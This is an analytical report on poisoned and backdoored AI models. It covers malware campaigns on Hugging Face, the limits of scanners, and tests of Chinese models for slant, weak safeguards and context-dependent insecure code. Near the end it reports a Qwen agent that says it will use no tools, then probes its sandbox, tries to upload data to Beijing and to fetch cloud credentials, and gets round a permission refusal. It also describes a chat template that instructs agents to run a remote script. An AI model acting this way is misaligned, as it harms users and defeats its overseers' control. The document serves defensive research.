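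Matsuoka sets out a similar list of conditions for data theft, and notes that the theft fails if any one of them is not met. He declines to multiply the probabilities because the available studies use incompatible scales and environments, which is a good reason not to trust any overall estimate. The formula is still useful for comparing precautions, since halving one factor halves the total even if we don't know the others.

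Nobody has a good figure for P(C). *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, mostly uploaded by individuals and some downloaded millions of times. These figures show that many people run altered weights from strangers, but not how many of those weights are poisoned.

The attacker has a lot of control over how likely the trigger is to appear. A rare phrase may never come up, while "summarize today's meetings" could come up every morning. A future date is certain to arrive. The attacker can also put a trigger on a web page or in an email that the agent will read.

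Estimating each factor separately from population averages can misstate the risk, because the people who download a particular model may differ from users in general. Suppose that 30 per cent of all users give their agents unrestricted access, but 90 per cent of those who download a certain uncensored coding model do. Using the average would then understate the risk from poisoning that model by a factor of three.

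Here is an example for one person who uses a coding agent for a year. **All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.**

| Condition | Illustrative probability | What the user can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chosen model is poisoned | 0.1% | Download from the original developer |
| The backdoor survives | 80% | Train the model further, with uncertain results |
| The trigger occurs | 30% | Very little without knowing the trigger |
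| The permissions are sufficient | 90% | Remove passwords, use a sandbox, limit outbound traffic |
| Nobody notices in time | 90% | Approve commands and monitor activity |

The 30 per cent is roughly what we get if the agent handles 100 prompts a day and one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. Multiplying everything gives

0.001 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.00019,

or about one chance in 5,100. Among 100,000 such users, about 19 would be harmed.

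If the user moves the agent into a sandbox with no valuable passwords and a short list of permitted sites, and this lowers the fourth factor from 90 to 5 per cent, the risk falls to about one in 93,000. If the user instead approves commands and catches half of the malicious ones, the last factor falls to 50 per cent and the risk to about one in 9,300. Downloading from the original developer might cut the first factor tenfold, which would lower the risk to about one in 51,000, but that doesn't help someone who wants a fine-tuned or uncensored version.

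Permissions are the easiest factor for most users to lower. Users can restrict them in an afternoon without knowing who made the backdoor or what triggers it, and the restriction works just as well if the trigger is common. If the trigger were certain to occur, the risk in this example would be about one in 1,500 with full permissions and one in 28,000 with restricted ones.

The same precaution does much less for a classifier or for code that will run elsewhere, because the harm comes from an output the user asked for. In those cases, users have the most control over which model they choose and how likely someone is to catch a bad output.

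## What has been found on model hubs, and how common is it?

The chance of picking a poisoned model is the hardest factor in that calculation to estimate. Published rates for Hugging Face range from about 1.5 malicious models per million to more than 3 per cent, mainly because people have counted different things.

### Early finds, some of them tests

The first widely reported count of malicious models was about 100, in JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* in 2024. The company looked most closely at one from a new account, baller423. Loading its pickle file opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's computer. The connection went to an address on a South Korean research network. Similar models then turned up under the account star23, one with a notice telling people not to download it.

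JFrog thought researchers might be responsible, but a harmless test usually does something like opening the calculator, and these models connected to real machines. Users of another star23 model reported its payload, and JFrog took this as a sign that they were victims. Hugging Face blocked that model. JFrog also let a payload connect from a decoy computer containing fake secrets. The attacker's server accepted the connection but sent no commands, and the connection ended after a day.

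It isn't clear how many of the 100 were attacks. JFrog wrote that its count excluded false positives, but also that most "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bug hunters trying to get code to run. Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face – GitHub для ИИ*, a Russian news item about the research, gives the number of truly malicious models as 10.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, made the first systematic count a few months later. They copied Hugging Face's public models to a mirror at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, and used a tool called MalHug to work out what any code inside the model files would do. Of 705,991 models, 91 were malicious. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 used Keras. Ten came from star23 and contained reverse shells that pointed to Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The researchers also read the flagged code by hand and classed some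 of it as proof-of-concept experiments that posed no direct harm.

One of the most clearly criminal examples researchers found was a dataset whose loading script stole saved passwords and cookies from Chrome and sent them to a remote server.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two more models with reverse shells, which Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, had not flagged as unsafe. The uploader had compressed the files with 7z instead of the usual ZIP and put an error in the pickle data just after the payload. Python would run the payload before reaching the error, but PickleScan reported an error on the broken file and missed the dangerous functions.

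The unusual compression also meant that PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open the files, so anyone who used it would have been safe. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like tests of a technique, and named no victims. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of hearing about them and changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

### Campaigns for money

The motives were much clearer in 2026. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May, was built for theft. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the loading script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. This let the attackers change the malware without touching the repository. The last stage worked only on Windows and collected browser passwords,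 Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier with an almost identical script. They had names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and one was falsely presented as a merge of the hobbyist Qwopus models. A server used in the campaign had also distributed malware that contacted a machine from an earlier attack with ValleyRAT, a remote-control program. The Hacker News reports that only Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, uses ValleyRAT. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns "possibly linked". Nobody has published a count of the victims.

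A campaign that began in September targeted servers with graphics processors. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the investigation by the company Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. If a user had switched on trust_remote_code, which lets a repository run its own Python files, the malware started before any model loaded.

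The most popular of these repositories contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it if anyone stopped it, and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later variant could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run such software. Together, the repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for the one without a model.

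This case has the best evidence of real infections. Pluto Security saw nine machines, probably in a single cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. According to Antipov, Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a currency called Pearl. One copy of the main repository was still online when the findings came out at the end of October.

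On 24 November, JFrog described a campaign that it believes an AI agent built and ran. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) says the agent, an attack tool called ARTEX, published a fake Llama model whose files searched the computer that loaded it for passwords and access keys. The payload sent whatever it found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

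Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and in doing so published its own OpenAI key, database password and list of tasks. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a fake Mistral model that contained no weights, and the hub did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The two repositories used for stolen data contained nothing from victims. The person directing the agent is unknown.

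Düzgün reported the two campaigns three days later, through a project called Malspark. Both used poisoned chat templates. The Mir2k account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected companies to release, presumably so that the attacker could fill them later. The other two offered uncensored models that contained the hidden Windows program, called ollie. Their templates were clean until 26 November, when Mir2k added the command that starts ollie.

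ThreatRoundup reports that ollie could then, among other things, steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. The other account, timdedid, published three identical small models. Their template contained an instruction for agents to run a script from a hacked website. Düzgün couldn't recover what the script would have installed next, so the script's purpose is unknown.

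The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the total had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face disabled the models. A copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models, with its altered template. Neither campaign has a publicly known victim.

There have been smaller cases too. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a 10.2 kB pickle file, found in March, that posed as a language model. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. The account was called LQCTestingSpace, so the file may have been another test, although its reverse shell pointed to a working server.

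Criminals also use Hugging Face as ordinary file storage. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* reports that a fake antivirus app fetched its malware from a repository there. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an attacker who stored stolen data in private datasets. Neither scheme requires anyone to load a model, so these cases don't show how many models are poisoned.

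All the confirmed model campaigns came from accounts with no established reputation, but attackers have had opportunities to do more harm. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 discovery of more than 1,500 exposed Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have given a stranger control of well-known models. In July 2026, an attacker used an autonomous AI agent to break into Hugging Face. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

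### Five counts, five meanings

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports the most alarming number, 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models by 1 April 2025. The company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories. The rate is 1.2 per cent if the 51,700 are versions and 3.7 per cent if they are repositories. People often get about 1.3 per cent by dividing the 51,700 by "over 4 million models", but that total counts versions, and one repository can have many.

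| Count | What it includes | Found | Out of | Per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI, earlier count | Models that use functions able to run any code | 3,354 | Over 400,000 models | About 8,400 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Malicious code in model files, some of it researchers' tests | 91 | 705,991 models | 129 |
| Protect AI, 2025 | Anything unsafe or suspicious | 51,700 | 4.47 million versions or 1.41 million repositories | 11,600 or 36,700 |
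| Ali and Case, 2026 | Malicious models in a test of scanners | 8 | 10,000 models | 800 |
| Düzgün, 2026 | Malicious models online on one day | 5 | 3,273,389 repositories | 1.5 |

Most of the gap between the top and bottom of this range comes from differences in what counts as unsafe. Protect AI's scanner treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because an attacker can disguise a harmful payload as an innocent one. That rule is sensible for a company deciding what to allow on its servers, but the resulting count doesn't measure how many uploaders meant harm. It can include both an ordinary image-recognition model that needs a custom component and a model that steals passwords.

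Ali and Case's monitoring tool watches what a model does, so their count is much closer to a count of real malware. The rate they found is also high, at one model in 1,250. But the sample was put together to compare scanners and may not resemble the hub as a whole. Even if it does, eight cases are too few to give a precise rate.

### Why most alarms are false

JFrog (2025) examined all the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning had labelled "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96 per cent were false alarms. JFrog was launching a competing scanner, so it had an interest in that result. But the result is consistent with independent work by Qin and colleagues, who found nothing malicious in the 21 recent "unsafe" files they inspected by hand.

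The Python function getattr made up about nine tenths of the risky function calls in a study of model files by Zhao and colleagues. It fetches part of an object by name, and an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous command, but none of the 3,775 uses they found were malicious.

JFrog's 96 per cent is for the "unsafe" label from one kind of scan, while Protect AI's total of 51,700 models also includes findings that are merely suspicious and covers other file formats. We therefore can't combine the two figures to estimate that the remaining 4 per cent of Protect AI's models, about 2,000, are malicious. The true number could be far lower.

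False alarms would outnumber real ones even with a much better scanner, because malicious models are so rare. If a fraction p of models are malicious, the scanner catches a share s of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

Qin's scanner wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of harmless models in its own test. If a scanner with that error rate caught every malicious model, and malicious models were as common as in Zhao's study (p = 0.000129), only about one in 55 of its alarms (1.8 per cent) would be real. For half of them to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless model in 7,750.

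Hugging Face generally labels suspicious models but leaves them available to users. In early 2025, more than 28,000 models had the "suspicious" label, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog reasonably worried that people would learn to ignore the label.

Even security companies don't use the word "malicious" consistently. JFrog cited a model from an account called MustEr as a dangerous one that other scanners had failed to mark as unsafe. It said the model showed "clear malicious intent", but the model opens the Windows calculator, which is harmless. JFrog's researchers had uploaded a test model from the same account a year earlier, so this one was probably theirs too.

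The scanners have missed real attacks, including the Qwen2 miners, the fake Mistral model and the Mir2k files. In the miners' case, the Protect AI and JFrog scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but didn't detect what the Python code was doing. We can't work out from published cases what share of attacks the scanners catch, because security companies are more likely to write about malware that everyone missed than about a crude payload that the hub labelled within minutes.

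### What the low count leaves out

Düzgün's rate of 1.5 per million covers every public repository, but the tool checks for poisoned templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so it would not count a repository whose only payload was a Python script. The Qwen2 miners worked that way, so the total would have excluded the surviving copy even if it was still online a month later.

The scan parsed 572,184 chat templates and covered 226,310 GGUF repositories. All five malicious models were GGUF files that claimed to be uncensored. That is 22 per million GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but someone who downloads an uncensored GGUF model faces a higher risk than the average for the whole hub.

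Zhao's count has a different gap because it covered pickle, Keras and TensorFlow files, as well as dataset loading scripts, but classed GGUF as a secure format. GGUF is secure in the sense that opening a file runs no code, but the count would have missed both of Düzgün's campaigns. The team also had to leave out about 55,000 models with restricted access. Of the repositories it did cover, 133,058 were empty, and excluding them raises the rate from 129 to 159 per million.

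The two studies looked for different kinds of attack, and the earlier total included tests, so the fall from 129 per million in 2024 to 1.5 in 2026 doesn't show that the hub became 80 times safer. Ferra.ru reports that a tenth of JFrog's finds were real attacks. If the same share applied to Zhao's 91 models, the 2024 rate of real attacks would have been about 13 per million.

A one-day scan can find far fewer malicious models than appear over a year, because it finds only what is online that day and malicious models often last less than a week. In a steady state, the number online at once is the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one survives. If that average is a week, finding five at once would imply about 260 a year. I wouldn't put much weight on that figure, since attacks come in bursts and Düzgün happened to look during a week with two of them.

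The 2026 campaigns involved at least 57 malicious repositories, including the file that halaali198 found. Eleven were the AI agent's test uploads and its storage for stolen data, and the other 46 posed as models people might want. That is about 14 per million repositories now on the hub, roughly nine times the snapshot rate. The count includes only campaigns that somebody found and described.

Moving the scan by a few days could also have changed the count greatly. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that on 29 and 30 November, criminals filled the two sites with pages that led visitors to password-stealing malware. JFrog counted 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face and at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. A scan that week would have found at least 206 malicious models if it had counted those repositories,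 but it might still have found five if it had counted only repositories with something harmful inside a model.

### Downloads and victims

Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person or server can download the same model many times. News reports often confuse downloads with affected users or computers. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, wrote that the Privacy Filter malware had reached "more than 240,000 computers", but that figure is the download count. Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, although Düzgün explains in the text that the number of affected users could be lower.

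In the Privacy Filter case, the count was almost certainly fake. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository had names in one of two patterns that a program could generate, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Whoever created those accounts probably inflated the downloads too. Even real visitors could be infected only if they ran the script on Windows.

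Researchers' downloads also count toward the totals. Zhao's team copied more than 700,000 models to its mirror, including malicious ones, and security companies download suspicious files to study them. These downloads could make up a large part of the count for an obscure model with a hundred downloads.

Most of these attacks also required a further step from the user after the download. The Qwen2 miners ran only if the user enabled trust_remote_code. Mir2k's victims had to paste a strange command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, and models downloaded before 26 November didn't include that instruction. The timdedid template could do harm only through an agent with permission to run commands.

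Download counts can also be too low. Hugging Face's count doesn't include downloads of the copy on Ollama, and a single download to a company's server can put many people at risk. Victims of password theft often don't know which file was responsible, so the lack of known victims in most of these cases is weak evidence that there were none. Still, the nine mining machines and the $5,000 are better guides to the damage from the Qwen2 campaign than its 32,000 downloads.

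### Backdoors in the weights

There is no publicly known, confirmed case of someone uploading a model with a backdoor in its weights to harm its users. In all the campaigns above, the attack was in a script, a pickle file, a template or a program hidden after the weights. The "silent backdoor" in the title of JFrog's 2024 article was a reverse shell.

The known examples are researchers' demonstrations, such as PoisonGPT in 2023. Semgrep and Microsoft warn about the threat, but neither has reported a real case.

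None of the scans behind the counts in the table could have found a backdoor trained into a model's weights, because the backdoored model uses the same operations as a clean one, with different numbers in the weights. The closest check in these scans is Protect AI's for "architectural backdoors", where the attacker adds operations to the model's structure. A scanner can look for those in the list of operations.

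The lack of cases is reassuring only to the extent that someone would be likely to find one. If hubs host n malicious models with backdoored weights, and each has a probability d of being discovered and reported, the chance that we would have heard of none is (1 − d)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/d.

| Chance that any one backdoor becomes public (illustrative) | Number of backdoored models at which hearing of none has a 5 per cent chance |
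| --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | About 28 |
| 1 per cent | About 300 |
| 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 |

At the lowest of these discovery rates, Hugging Face could host 3,000 backdoored models, or about 900 per million, and we might easily have heard of none. That would be seven times the rate of malicious files in Zhao's study. The calculation also assumes that each discovery is independent. If the backdoored models have all escaped notice for the same reason, such as hardly anyone examining weights, the lack of reports is even weaker evidence that they are rare.

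The value of d depends on the backdoor. One that makes an agent download a script leaves a command in the log and a connection to a strange address, and an investigator who found those could test the model. If thousands of people were running models like that, somebody would probably have traced an infection back to one by now. A backdoor that adds a plausible security flaw for one customer leaves nothing so obvious. The absence of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread, noisy attacks through the weights, but very weak evidence against rare, targeted ones.

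Criminals appear to have adopted poisoned templates faster than the PoisonGPT technique. Düzgün notes that Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and attackers were using the idea by November 2026, 16 months later. No criminal imitation of PoisonGPT is known after more than three years. This is surely partly because a poisoned template is easier to find, but templates and scripts are also better tools for most thieves. The Qwen2 miner started working as soon as a victim loaded it, without a trigger, and the timdedid template needed only a few added lines to instruct an agent.

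Criminals may not bother to backdoor models while easier methods work. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since ProjectDiscovery planted a working backdoor in an agent's model for less than $50. An attacker who wants to stay inside one organisation for years would care much more about leaving nothing for a file scanner to find.

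## Have states planted hidden behaviour in models?

No published evidence shows that any state has planted a backdoor in a model's weights, although an attacker willing to wait years to reach one organisation seems more likely to be an intelligence service than a thief. Researchers have found other problems in Chinese models, which politicians and news reports often present as signs of a backdoor. But a model can repeat the Communist Party's view of Taiwan, help with a phishing email or write careless code without having a secret trigger.

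### Four claims

| Claim | What would establish it | What would still be unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is censored or slanted | The same political questions put to several models in several languages | Whether it also does anything hidden |
| Its safeguards are weak | The same malicious requests and hijacking attempts tried on comparable models | Whether the developer wanted this or just spent little on safety |
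| It writes less secure code in some contexts | The same coding tasks with only the context changed, repeated often enough to rule out chance | Why the context matters |
| Somebody planted a backdoor | A behaviour that serves an attacker, plus evidence of intent, such as the training examples, an internal order or a server used for spying | How many other models have one |

Outsiders can test the first three claims with enough prompts. The fourth also depends on what somebody at the laboratory decided to do. Strange behaviour is evidence of sabotage only if it is more likely in a sabotaged model than in one that went wrong by accident:

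odds(planted | result) = odds(planted) × P(result | planted) / P(result | accident)

A Chinese model will probably refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre whether or not it has a backdoor, so a refusal hardly changes the odds that it has one. The odds would rise greatly if the model sent customers' passwords to a server that a spy agency was known to use.

### What the US government tested

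The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the government. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The same model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique (wording meant to get round refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

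This shows that the second claim is true of those versions of DeepSeek. But whoever writes the text that an agent reads can try to hijack it without the developer's help. China's rivals could exploit the weakness as easily as China could, so it would give China little advantage.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, answers from a later model by the Chinese company Moonshot agreed with an average of about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

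Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025 and says that the slant deepens with every new model. Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't fit that pattern. It scored about the same in Chinese as R1-0528, previously the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but CAISI called it relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The slant does extend beyond Chinese affairs. According to the essay, Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

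None of the key findings for DeepSeek or Kimi K2 Thinking reports a search for hidden triggers, so they don't show whether the models have backdoors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless said the DeepSeek results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The model-maker Eric Hartford has criticised this kind of framing.

An essay in Just Security lists backdoors, alongside jailbreaks and slant, among the things testers can measure. That seems optimistic for backdoors with unknown triggers. The essay is more convincing on how little testing there has been. The UK's AI Security Institute had published evaluations only of American systems until 2026, when it assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. Of the big cloud companies, only Microsoft has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and it now says in its documentation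 that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly.

### What HiddenLayer examined

HiddenLayer's analysis of R1 found no country-specific backdoor, which counts in DeepSeek's favour, but this finding is also narrower than it sounds. In *DeepSh\*t*, published within days of the model's release, HiddenLayer's Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) report that they read the Python code in the official repository and found nothing overtly malicious or suspicious. The code was worth checking because R1 needed trust_remote_code to run. They also found that three of the repository's files, two of them Python code, were identical to those of DeepSeek's previous model. They warned that the code could change at any moment and that other people's copies might differ.

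The team then examined a smaller version of R1, built on Alibaba's Qwen2. Its computational graph (the sequence of operations it performs) was very similar to those of Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi-3 and other models. Such a comparison could reveal added operations, but not a backdoor trained into the weights.

The rest of the published work covered censorship and known attacks, including a jailbreak from two years earlier that still worked. Martin and colleagues don't describe searching the weights for triggers, and they advised against using R1 in production until other researchers had examined it further. So their write-up is good evidence that the repository's code was clean in January 2025, but it provides very little evidence about the weights.

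According to Gradient Flow, Martin also argued more generally that a model running on a company's own machines won't send data to China by itself, and that its weights have no special technical weakness just because they come from China. Both statements are true, but the first offers little reassurance to anyone who runs the model as an agent.

A Swiss bachelor's thesis, *Detecting Hidden Backdoors in Large Language Models*, looked for suspicious network traffic from several versions of R1. It found some anomalies, but none suggested malice. The thesis calls its results inconclusive because it used few prompts and observed the models only briefly.

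### Worse code for Tibet and Falun Gong

The best evidence for the third claim comes from an experiment on DeepSeek-R1 by the security company CrowdStrike. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each run five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The words added to the system prompt had nothing to do with the task. For example, one prompt asked for code to handle PayPal payments and mentioned that it was for a financial institution based in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the raw model, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't have affected the answers.

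A second language model rated the security of the code. It was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's ratings of 85 of the answers.

R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt had no added words, and 27.2 per cent of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. These figures are the source of the widely repeated claim that sensitive topics make insecure code up to 50 per cent more likely. The relative increase was 43 per cent and the absolute increase 8.2 percentage points, or about one extra vulnerable answer in 12.

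The Tibet figure isn't very strong evidence on its own. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 of them. If the baseline also has 250 answers and all the answers are independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Among 120 comparisons, we would expect three or four such gaps by chance. CrowdStrike's broader finding, that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) led to significantly less secure code, is more persuasive because the topics are related and someone could have predicted that they would matter.

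R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes it worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then gave a one-line refusal.

CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the behaviour may be an accidental result of training the model to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things. Other researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. R1's negative associations may have affected the code it writes in a similar way.

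I think R1's bad code is much more likely to be a side effect of censorship than sabotage. Somebody sabotaging Falun Gong's software would want the group to keep using the model, and refusing nearly half its requests would drive it away. An attacker would also want to choose the flaw. Mada's backdoor added the same line every time, whereas R1 wrote bad code somewhat more often than usual, with varying mistakes. The small effect doesn't rule out intent, because a saboteur might prefer one that is easier to deny.

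A smaller R1 model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases. A model can apparently pick up such associations from another model's output, so a developer who trains on that output could pass them on without knowing.

### The study behind the "sleeper agent" headlines

In June 2026, news reports compared Chinese coding models to sleeper agents that write worse code for Americans. The reports were based on *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a study that the US defence contractor Booz Allen announced on 5 June. The study tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on writing programs, adding features to those programs and finding security flaws.

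For the main result, the researchers asked for the same program with and without a statement that it was for a US government agency. They then compared the vulnerability scores:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

The claim that Chinese models write worse code for the US government therefore depends mostly on one model. Kimi's code didn't get worse, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, below Claude's. Some summaries get this wrong. For example, OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Kimi among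 the models that produced significantly more vulnerable code.

It is also hard to tell how reliable the 130 per cent figure is. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 test runs, but because of refusals the researchers scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. Five models, eight tasks, 27 system prompts and two languages make 2,160 combinations, so there was less than one scored run for every two combinations. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but the main report doesn't give the number of runs or the margin of error behind each percentage.

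Suppose a model averaged one flaw per program for an ordinary user and 2.3 for a federal agency. That difference would be fairly convincing with 15 programs of each kind, but could easily be chance with only five of each.

A better comparison would also include agencies of other governments. If Qwen wrote equally bad code for a French ministry, the cause might be that it writes more elaborate programs for any government, with more places for mistakes. Booz Allen used Russian versions of its prompts as a control only in a separate test of whether models refuse politically sensitive work. It says every Chinese model in that test refused the China version "in all cases", but the highest average refusal rate in its own chart is 80 per cent.

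It is also unclear whether the code came from online services or locally hosted models. The main report lists both among the test conditions, but a company representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online instead of downloading them. An online provider can add its own instructions or filters, so someone who downloaded Qwen3-Coder might not see the same effect.

Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural, because a government employee would be unlikely to announce an employer that way. He also said the published evidence couldn't support claims about Chinese models in general. The AI researcher Lennart Heim thought the study credible but found it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers on purpose. He suspected they were a side effect of training models to follow the party line, and doubted that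 the difference was large in practice. But he said an agency's name could reach a model without an unnatural prompt, because coding agents read existing files, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns it.

CrowdStrike's experiment is the closest thing to a replication, but it tested an older model from another company. Its prompts included the phrases "based in the USA" and "for a government organization", but the examples CrowdStrike gives of significantly worse code involve Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. The experiment supports the idea that irrelevant political words can affect code, but it doesn't confirm that Chinese models write worse code for Americans.

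Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and that it saw no models inserting backdoors. It still recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. The company also promotes its own ability to test foreign models, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm about them.

### Qwen and the server in Beijing

A dispute in October 2026 came closer to the popular idea of a Chinese backdoor. The Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model released in August, on a Microsoft benchmark for AI security analysts. Constantin (2026) gives the sequence of events in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*.

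The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the machine's DNS settings, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. It also checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection.

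The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. A small company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would see it at most about once every ten days. Cohere gives the example of a service with 10 million calls a week, which could see it up to 100 times a week.

Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23 to 36 per cent of them, the model tried to contact 169.254.169.254, the address from which servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials.

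When the researchers then added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5 to 23 per cent. The most common of those hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

Critics objected that this method steers the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happens. The Indian Express reported the dispute. The objection is easier to see if we split the probability in two:

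P(suspicious request) = P(model starts such a command) × P(suspicious request | model starts such a command)

(This ignores other routes to the same request.) Cohere set the first factor to one by typing the start of the command itself. The second factor can be 23 per cent even when the product is below one in 100,000.

Part of the increase is also unsurprising, because a command to save a download is incomplete without an address, and 92 per cent of the continuations supplied one. If all these percentages are shares of continuations, about one address in eight was on the watchlist before the change and one in four after it. The 46-fold rise in watchlist hosts then combines a 23-fold rise in addresses of any kind with a doubling of the proportion on the watchlist.

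Outside researchers suggested that the behaviour came from training. Developers teach a model to act as an agent by having it practise in thousands of simulated workplaces. If Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default and occasionally done it when it shouldn't have.

This explanation fits the details well. The upload contained a test string and none of the user's data, the address belonged to the model's maker, and the same prompt didn't reliably trigger the upload. In another test, Qwen tried to create a temporary disk in memory without administrator rights, then used a Linux trick to get round the refusal. That looks like the behaviour of an agent trained to finish tasks by any available means, and has no obvious connection to spying. But a spy might well send a harmless string first to check that the connection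 worked.

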